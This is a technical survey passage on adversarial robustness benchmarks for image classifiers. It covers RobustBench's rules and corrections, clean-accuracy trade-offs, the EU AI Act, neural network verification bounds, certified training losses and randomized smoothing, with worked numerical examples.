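AutoAttack was a clear improvement on the tests most researchers had been using. Talluri recounts that Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. It also lowered the score of the larger TRADES model, a defence that holds up well, from 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD to 53.08% on RobustBench.

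### Models that RobustBench excludes

AutoAttack gives reliable results only on some kinds of model, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero. Many of these models round their inputs to a few levels, as thermometer encoding does. Gradient attacks don't work on them, random search is a weaker substitute, and BPDA is hard to standardise because it needs an approximation chosen for each defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence with competitive robustness that relied on zero gradients alone.

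Models with randomised predictions are also excluded. They may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition for them. The usual way to attack such models is to average gradients over many runs, but this is not always enough.

RobustBench also excludes models that run an optimisation loop at prediction time, for example to find a cleaned-up version of the image before classifying it. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or takes a lot of computation, and a good attack usually needs several hand-designed losses.

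These restrictions make the scores more reliable but limit the leaderboard to defences that AutoAttack can test. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they will relax the rules if there is a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. An excluded model is not necessarily weak. Randomized smoothing, for example, relies on random noise but has provable guarantees.

Models with certified robustness may enter if they meet the rules. One small certified network on the CIFAR-10 board has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a listed certified accuracy of 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%. No other entry on that board lists a certified figure.

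### Corrections from outside attacks

The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves and invite anyone to send results from other attacks. If another attack gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows it as the "best known robust accuracy" and ranks the model by it. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they may be unreliable, and the maintainers then try adaptive attacks.

These corrections have mattered most for defences that add a component to an existing robust network. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) added an operator that replaces small deviations of a feature from its mean with the mean itself, and reported records of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. The operator's gradient is zero over some ranges of input, and APGD combined with BPDA later lowered both scores. Another defence added a neural ODE block, which processes the features as a dynamical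 system meant to return to the same state after a small disturbance. Adversarial examples made on the network without this block reduced the defence's accuracy by about 7 points.

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
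| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the addition appeared to help under AutoAttack, but the best known figure is now below that of the original network. These figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the additions did harm, but there is no longer evidence that they helped. The warning flag appeared for the neural ODE but not for any of the three MeanSparse models.

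Outside attacks have made much less difference to plain adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-10 board, no such network with an outside result lost more than 0.13 points of robust accuracy. An attack called MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best that current attacks can do on such networks.

### Leading scores

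The following figures are for ℓ∞ perturbations. The CIFAR rows come from copies of the leaderboards saved in April 2026, and the ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 study of the models on RobustBench. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its leaderboard uses half the perturbation radius of the CIFAR leaderboards.

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Date |
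|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | July 2026 |

The ImageNet figure deserves less confidence than the other two because it is the AutoAttack score of another MeanSparse model. Stronger attacks erased the gain from MeanSparse in all three CIFAR cases, so the 59.56% that Amini and colleagues report for the network without MeanSparse is the safer estimate of what adversarial training has achieved on ImageNet. The best published result may be higher than either number, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which describes training very large models on web-scale data, also claims ImageNet records under AutoAttack.

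The CIFAR boards also lag behind published results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 44.07% and 82.45% on CIFAR-100. All four numbers exceed those of the leaders, but neither April board lists the models. The robust figures come from the authors' own AutoAttack runs. They seem plausible because the models are standard vision transformers trained with TRADES, with no added component that would obstruct an attack.

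The newest entries on both boards date from 2024. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed on 31 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. A model's absence from the boards is therefore weak evidence against a recent claim.

### The loss of clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but does not show how accurate the same network would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel tried to provide this comparison for 186 models on four boards by subtracting the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture from each robust model's clean accuracy. In 94 of the 184 comparisons, no such figure existed, so Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy.

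| Board | Models | Mean loss, all comparisons | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is too high because of an apparent error in the proxies. Bunzel reports that the MeanSparse model loses 20.21 points on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 75.13%. The ordinary network would therefore have to score 95.34%, which is the accuracy Bunzel gives for the proxy, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%, about 5.5 points above the current CIFAR-100 leader. The leader's real loss may be somewhat greater because it is a larger network, but 20 points is not credible.

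The averages are also a poor guide to the best models, because they give equal weight to every entry on a board, including old models and broken defences. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, the smallest loss of clean accuracy among the exact matches is 2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% robust accuracy.

A recent WideResNet-28-10 with 67.31% robust accuracy makes a better example. Its clean accuracy of 92.44% is 3.6 points below Bunzel's reference for the architecture and 2.3 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard. For strong CIFAR-10 models, a loss of 2 to 4 points therefore seems more typical than the average of 7.6. Even this may understate the loss from adversarial training, because the robust network learned from 20 million generated images as well as the original data, and those images might have improved an ordinary network too.

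### What a rank leaves out

Entries from the same researchers show how much a model's rank depends on things other than its training algorithm. Gowal and colleagues trained two WideResNet-70-16 networks in 2020. The one trained with extra images has 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ranks 13th, while the one trained without them has 57.14% and ranks 47th. In 2021 they trained networks of three sizes with 100 million generated images each, and robust accuracy rose with size from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%.

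Wu and colleagues varied the data more directly by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were generated. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. Longer training and a larger network helped too. A base-size transformer trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, while a larger one trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97%, the best result Wu and colleagues report.

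All of these transformers used TRADES. The original TRADES network from 2019 scores 53.08% on the leaderboard, so the same training objective has produced models almost 22 points apart. That gap is much larger than the gain most papers claim for a new training method. A new method may therefore rank near the top mainly because of the resources used with it.

The board's "extra data" column does not solve this problem. The CIFAR-10 leader trained with 300 million generated images, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set, but the column marks it as using no extra data. The generated images appear only in a note. Filtering the board for models without extra data therefore leaves models with very different training sets. The amount of computation used in training varies just as widely, and the board has no column for it. Habibi and colleagues put the leader's training at about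 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Ranking by robust accuracy also hides the trade-off with clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, ranks sixth on CIFAR-10 with 69.71% robust and 95.19% clean accuracy. It is 4 points less robust than the leader and 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. Which model is better depends on how often attacks occur. Small gaps in robust accuracy may also be noise, because with 10,000 test images the sampling error on the leader's score is about ±0.9 points at 95% confidence.

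The MeanSparse results illustrate the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues saw in any fixed suite. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples for other reasons. Talluri cites work by Guo and colleagues on "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the search in a poor direction. The attack by Guo and colleagues, which handles the terms separately, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

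Finally, each board covers one norm and one radius, and robustness within that limit may not carry over to other changes. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's other corruptions, but an attacker can choose unfavourable cases. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case over these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

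### A claim the rules cannot rank

Habibi and colleagues claim higher robustness on CIFAR-10 than any model on the leaderboard, without adversarial training. Their method, oscillatory predictive learning, builds a network from small rotating vectors that behave like coupled oscillators, with neighbouring units pulling one another towards agreement. The researchers hope that if an attacker disturbs some units, the others will pull them back. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify images.

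The reported robust accuracy, averaged over five trained networks, is 76.63% at ε = 8/255, with 86.81% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader took about 358 times as much computation to train. If the robustness is real, the result would be important, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and its best scores have depended on enormous amounts of generated data.

The oscillators start in random positions, which randomises the model's predictions, so RobustBench's rules exclude the model. Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. It runs two APGD attacks, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR, averages each gradient over 20 random draws, and omits FAB and Square Attack. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

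One of their own further tests gives a reason for doubt. Adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50 reduced the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%. This attack never used the network's gradients, yet it was more effective than one that did, which is a common symptom of gradient masking. Square Attack, however, left accuracy at 81.81%, and PGD became steadily more effective as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100, both of which are evidence against masking. Even so, the network in the transfer test has a robust accuracy of at most 70.59%, below the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71%. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further.

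The effect also depends on the dimension of the oscillators. With two-dimensional oscillators the network appears robust, but with four-dimensional ones clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are too tightly coupled for an attacker to move them independently. Or they may make the gradients harder to use. Gradient attacks alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

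The neural ODE on the leaderboard is a useful precedent because it also relied on a dynamical system to absorb disturbances and did worse against adversarial examples made on another network. Habibi and colleagues ran all the tests of oscillatory predictive learning described here, and an independent adaptive attack would be much more informative than another run of the same suite. They also describe a version without randomness, which RobustBench could test in the usual way if it meets the other rules.

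### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Adversarial examples are among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate. The Article does not set a norm, perturbation radius, attack suite or minimum score, but the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider could use a RobustBench score as part of its evidence, but the Article gives the score no special standing. Talluri cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues that relates the Article to the terminology of machine-learning robustness and identifies legal difficulties in turning the Article into technical standards.

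The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had given providers more time to prepare by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

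## Verification and certified training with computed bounds

Verifiers provide the lower bound on true robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an image with its correct label and a value of ε, and tries to prove that the network correctly classifies every image in the box.

### The verification problem

Let z_i(x′) be the network's logit for class i on the altered image x′, and let y be the correct class. The verifier has to determine whether

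min over x′ in the box, and over i ≠ y, of z_y(x′) − z_i(x′)

is greater than zero. The verifier does not need the exact value of this smallest margin. Any lower bound above zero proves that the network is robust on that image, and any single x′ with a negative margin is an adversarial example.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, a result that Kaulen and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021). A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of hard search problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

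One of those problems is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes every clause true. A small ReLU network can encode it. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so the box has centre 0.5 and ε = 0.5. The margin is a sum of terms, one for each clause and one for each variable. The clause "a or b or not c" contributes ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 for the one true-false assignment that breaks the clause and 0 for the other seven. The variable a contributes a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. No term is negative in the box, so the margin is zero only where every term is zero, which happens only at an assignment that satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always tell whether the smallest margin is positive could therefore decide satisfiability.

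Verification is NP-hard in the worst case, but many networks are much easier to verify. Incomplete verifiers compute a quick lower bound and return no answer if it is not positive. Complete verifiers always reach an answer but may take exponential time. Certified training produces networks that are easy to verify.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest lower bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, whose margin is

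z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At x = (0.5, 0.3) the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This network is small enough to solve exactly. For ε below 0.4, x₁ + x₂ stays positive, so z equals 2x₂ wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. The attacker does best by lowering x₂ by ε, which gives a worst-case margin of 0.6 − 2ε. The input is therefore safe for every ε below 0.3.

With ε = 0.2, IBP goes as follows:

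1. The inputs lie in x₁ ∈ [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ ∈ [0.1, 0.5].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.6.
3. After the ReLUs, the first unit lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 0.6.
4. The margin is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The true worst-case margin is 0.2, so no attack can succeed, but IBP fails to certify the input. For general ε, the IBP bound is 0.6 − 4ε, so it certifies the input only when ε < 0.15, half the true limit.

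The slack enters at step 4, where IBP gives both units their worst values at once, although no single input produces both. The first unit reaches its minimum of 0.4 only when x₁ = 0.3, and the second reaches its maximum of 0.6 only when x₁ = 0.7. An interval records a number's range but not which inputs change it, so IBP loses the connection between units that share an input. The errors compound in deeper networks, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier findings that they grow exponentially with depth.

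In return, bounding the whole network with IBP takes only about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, because for a linear layer with weights W, IBP multiplies the centre of the box by W and the half-widths by the absolute values of W.

The looseness of the bound depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. For ε below 0.3, the example's margin also equals 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) everywhere in the box. A second network that computes the margin this way gives the same output on every permitted input, so it is exactly as robust. But for ε between 0.1 and 0.3, IBP gives this network a bound of 0.8 − 4ε, which certifies the input up to ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.18, the bound is −0.12 for the first network and 0.08 for the second, so IBP proves only the second robust. Certified training can therefore look for weights that are easy to bound.

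### Tighter linear bounds

CROWN, an incomplete verifier from 2018, keeps track of the inputs by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of constants. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe its rules. Suppose the input v of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least zero or u is at most zero, the unit is stable, meaning that it never switches within that range, and it needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is "unstable", and CROWN uses these bounds:

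- The upper bound is the straight line from zero at v = l to u at v = u, which is u(v − l)/(u − l).
- The lower bound is zero if −l ≥ u, and v otherwise.

CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each hidden unit with its lower bound where its coefficient is positive and with its upper bound where it is negative. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then substitutes the worst corner of the box.

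In the example at ε = 0.2, the first hidden unit is stable and equals x₁ + x₂. The second has l = −0.2 and u = 0.6, so its upper bound is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting both gives

z ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.15

The right-hand side is smallest at x = (0.3, 0.1), where it equals 0.075 + 0.175 − 0.15 = 0.1, so CROWN certifies the input and IBP does not. Most of IBP's slack disappears because CROWN combines the contributions of both hidden units, so x₁ appears only once. The remaining slack comes from the straight line, which is 0.3 at this corner, while the true ReLU output is 0.2. For ε between 0.1 and 0.3, CROWN's bound is 0.7 − 3ε, so it certifies the input up to about ε = 0.233. Below ε = 0.1, both units are stable and the bound is exact.

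### Branch and bound

To close the remaining gap, a verifier can split the problem at an unstable unit and bound the two cases separately. In the example at ε = 0.2, only the second unit is unstable:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the unit passes its input through, so z = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2 in the box.
- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, the unit outputs zero, so z = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4 in the box.

The smaller of the two bounds, 0.2, is the exact answer. In a larger network, if a case's bound is still negative, the verifier splits that case again at another unstable unit, a procedure called branch and bound. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve it exactly, so the search must end with a proof or a counterexample. But 30 unstable units allow up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, cases, so the method is useful only if good bounds settle most of them early.

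The bound in each case can improve further if the verifier uses the condition that defines the case. Where x₁ < x₂, the sum x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2x₁, which is at least 0.6, whereas the simple bound gave 0.4. The verifier α,β-CROWN applies this idea at scale by running in parallel on graphics processors. It adds a multiplier β for each split, which brings the condition into the linear bound, and adjusts these multipliers and the slopes α of the ReLU lower bounds to make the final bound as tight as possible.

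A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every image only if it has unlimited time. Kaulen and colleagues stopped α,β-CROWN after 1,000 seconds per image, a typical limit, and an image without a proof by then counts as uncertified. Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the verifier, the hardware and the time limit, although more computation can only raise it. At 1,000 seconds each, 10,000 test images could take up to 116 days on one machine, but most images take much less time. For the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues verified at ε = 2/255, the total was 1,585 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced it to 227 hours without changing which networks came out best.

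The gain from branch and bound depends on the network and the radius. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce published results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method described below. At 2/255, incomplete verification certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 test images and complete verification certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

Complete verifiers also usually fail on networks from ordinary adversarial training. Mao and colleagues tested a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and they list the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are too few to establish that, because a network with 25% certified accuracy would produce no certificates in ten tries about 6% of the time. The result shows that certified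 accuracy is far below 72%, and nearly all of the network's apparent robustness remains unproven.

### Four certified training losses

Certified training tries to avoid this by including a computed bound in the training loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. In the example at ε = 0.2, the true worst margin is 0.2, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.598. PGD started from the original input finds this worst case, so adversarial training would use this loss. Certified training methods replace it with other values.

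**IBP.** The loss uses the IBP margin, here −0.2, and equals 0.798. Training on the full radius from the start is unstable, so researchers raise ε gradually from zero. Early versions also began with the ordinary loss on unaltered images and shifted the weight to the IBP loss as training went on.

**CROWN-IBP** uses IBP to bound the hidden units and CROWN's backward pass only for the final output, because running CROWN at every layer takes too much computation during training. The example has a single hidden layer, so CROWN-IBP gives the same margin (0.1) and loss (0.644) as CROWN. Training usually moves from this bound towards plain IBP as ε increases.

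**SABR.** SABR uses an attack to search for a point with high loss, then uses IBP to bound the loss over a small box around that point instead of the whole permitted box. The small box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts its centre if needed to keep it inside the permitted box. In the example, PGD moves from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.02 and centre (0.5, 0.12). IBP gives a margin of 0.16 over this box, and the loss is 0.616.

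**MTL-IBP.** The loss is a weighted average of the IBP loss and the adversarial loss:

α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_adv

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in the verifier's name. With α = 0.1, the example gives 0.1 × 0.798 + 0.9 × 0.598 = 0.618.

The IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds are never lower than the true worst-case loss. The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are also above it in this example, but only because PGD found the worst point. If PGD had stayed at the original input, SABR's loss would have been 0.467 and MTL-IBP's 0.474, both well below the true worst-case loss of 0.598. A low value of either loss during training is therefore not proof of robustness.

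Training without a guaranteed bound does not weaken the final certificates, because a verifier works only with the finished weights and its proof is equally valid whatever loss produced them. Training has to find weights that are both robust and easy to verify, and an estimate that is sometimes too low can do this better than a guaranteed bound that is usually far too high. Mao and colleagues report that methods without a guaranteed bound have been more effective.

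The reason seems to be that the pure IBP loss constrains the network too much. The loss is often high because the bound is loose, and tightening the bound during training reduces accuracy. A small λ or α weakens this constraint. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, lowered the IBP weight in a related loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network verifiable.

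### Why the loosest bound trains best

All four losses use IBP, which is odd because IBP is the loosest of the standard bounds. Jovanović and colleagues compared five bounds, using each for both training and verification. They measured tightness separately, on an MNIST network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, where a larger area means a tighter bound. The table gives MNIST results for ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255, both with small convolutional networks.

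| Bound | Tightness | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

DeepZ resembles CROWN but always uses a lower line parallel to the upper one. hBox uses constant bounds for unstable units and keeps exact linear expressions elsewhere. Here, CROWN-IBP refers only to the bound, without the shift to IBP during training. With the shift, the method can often beat plain IBP.

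Tightness cannot be harmful in itself. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies a network on every image where IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues point out that a perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox. The problem must lie in how gradient descent behaves on the tighter losses, and they identify two properties that could make it fail.

One is that the bound can be discontinuous in the weights. CROWN chooses the lower bound of an unstable unit by comparing −l with u, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse the choice. Jovanović and colleagues give a minimal example with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. IBP gives exactly 1 throughout this range, and CROWN does too when w is at most zero. Once w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to the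 other lower bound for the unit, and its result drops to w, which is close to zero. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect this drop. hBox has similar jumps where a unit becomes stable, while IBP and DeepZ have none.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's output bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and each layer builds further ratios from these, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the formula from Jovanović and colleagues gives a degree of up to 60,000, compared with 1 for IBP. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that the loss has many places where gradient descent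 can get stuck.

Every bound in the table except IBP is discontinuous, highly sensitive or both, but with only five bounds this could be a coincidence. Jovanović and colleagues found stronger evidence by deliberately loosening IBP's limits before every ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. The jumping versions were never looser than the constant one, so if only tightness mattered, they should have worked at least as well. At one setting, training with the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 78.3%, but the version with the most jumps reached only 11.3%, about the same as a network that always gives the same answer. When the loosening was very slight, the jumps made no visible difference.

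Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds. Holding CROWN's lower bound fixed removed the jumps but made CROWN much looser, and other changes had similar side effects. None of the modified bounds beat IBP.

A bound's tightness on an ordinary network is also a poor predictor of its tightness on a network that has adapted to it during training. Melis and colleagues cite work showing that IBP training tightens a network's IBP bounds, while training with other bounds does not. Mao and colleagues report 35.28% certified accuracy and 35.48% accuracy under attack for an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, which leaves only 0.2% of images undecided.

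### What relaxations cannot prove

A relaxation replaces the set of values a network can produce with a larger, simpler set. For some robust classifiers, a given relaxation may not yield a proof for any network that implements them, however well training works.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved such a result for IBP using the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, labelled −, + and − respectively. A network with one hidden layer can be robust around each point at every radius below 1, because the boundaries between classes can lie halfway between neighbouring points. But there is no ReLU network of any size for which IBP proves robustness around all three points at every radius below 1.

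The output must be positive just to the left of the midpoint 1 and negative just to the right, so it is zero at 1. By the same reasoning, it is zero at the midpoint −1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, there is an interval strictly between them for which IBP's range includes that output. IBP's range therefore includes zero for some radius below 1, and IBP fails to prove robustness at that radius.

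A concrete family of networks shows how much this costs. Let

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − t) − k·ReLU(−x − t), with t = 1 − 1/k

For any k of at least 1, this network is robust around all three points at every radius below 1. Around the middle point, each ReLU is active for some inputs in the interval, but the two are never active at the same input. IBP counts both as if they were active together, so it proves robustness only for radii below 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.95 for k = 10. This limit approaches 1 as k and the weights grow, but never reaches it.

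Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on real images. This claim seems too strong, because the theorem rules out having proofs at every radius up to the midpoint, while a benchmark requires a proof at only one fixed radius. They cite a 2020 theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev showing that networks suited to IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so a provable network exists at any fixed radius short of the midpoint. That network might have to be very large or have very steep slopes, as in the example, and training might not find it.

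Their result for networks with a single hidden layer does apply at a fixed radius. If there are at least ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 points, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, no such network allows IBP to prove robustness at radius r for all of them. For r = 0.5, halfway to the class boundary, the limit applies to nine or more points. Modern image classifiers have more layers, so this does not bound their certified accuracy either.

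In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked whether tighter relaxations escape these limits. They looked for networks on which the relaxation gives exactly the right output range. For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations partly escape the limits. They can analyse a larger class of functions exactly, and they can allow exponentially more networks that represent the same function. But for some convex, increasing, piecewise linear functions of several variables, no ReLU network that represents the function can be analysed exactly, even with the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

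The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by CROWN's line and below by both of its lower bounds. In the two-input example, using the whole triangle still gives a worst margin of 0.1 at ε = 0.2 instead of the exact 0.2, because only the upper line matters there. Closing this gap requires splitting the unit or using a relaxation that considers several neurons together, which Jovanović and colleagues describe as too computationally demanding for training. The bound of 0.1 is still enough for a certificate, which only requires a positive bound. The theorem of Baader and colleagues rules out only exactness, so it does not establish how many images must remain uncertified.

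### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, has the highest certified accuracies reported for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. It keeps the IBP part of MTL-IBP's loss but replaces the adversarial part. The network instead learns to reproduce, on attacked images, the class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture gives for the unaltered images.

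| Network | ε | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| Its teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| Its teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |

The teachers' certified figures again rest on ten images each.

For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could add less than one point. The network itself is not very robust, and it misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images. Mao and colleagues report that ordinary training gives the same seven-layer architecture 91.27% clean accuracy, so certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points at 2/255 and almost 38 at 8/255. The top network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, more than 37 points above the AD-CERT network, but it is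 also much bigger and was trained on far more data.

Progress has been greater at 2/255 than at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues list 2021 results for plain IBP training of 52.85% at 2/255 and 34.97% at 8/255. Results have since improved by about 12 points at 2/255 and by less than one point at 8/255. At 8/255, AD-CERT leads the next-best ReLU method by 0.32 points. This lead may be noise, since Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points when they trained the same method with different random seeds.

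SortNet, an architecture that does not use ReLUs, does better at the larger radius of 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. Its layers limit how much any output can change when the input changes by a given amount, so the bound is part of the network's design. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, lower than AD-CERT's.

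## Guarantees from smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

Like SortNet, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks limit how much the output can change when the input changes. They work on much larger networks, without bounding individual units or splitting cases for each image. Randomized smoothing runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Lipschitz networks limit the rate of change in every layer. Both methods work most naturally in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the largest change to any one pixel value.

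### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing starts from any classifier f, the "base classifier". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for every pixel value. In other words, g gives the answer that f gives most often on noisy copies of x. If that answer has probability p, and p is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

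R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

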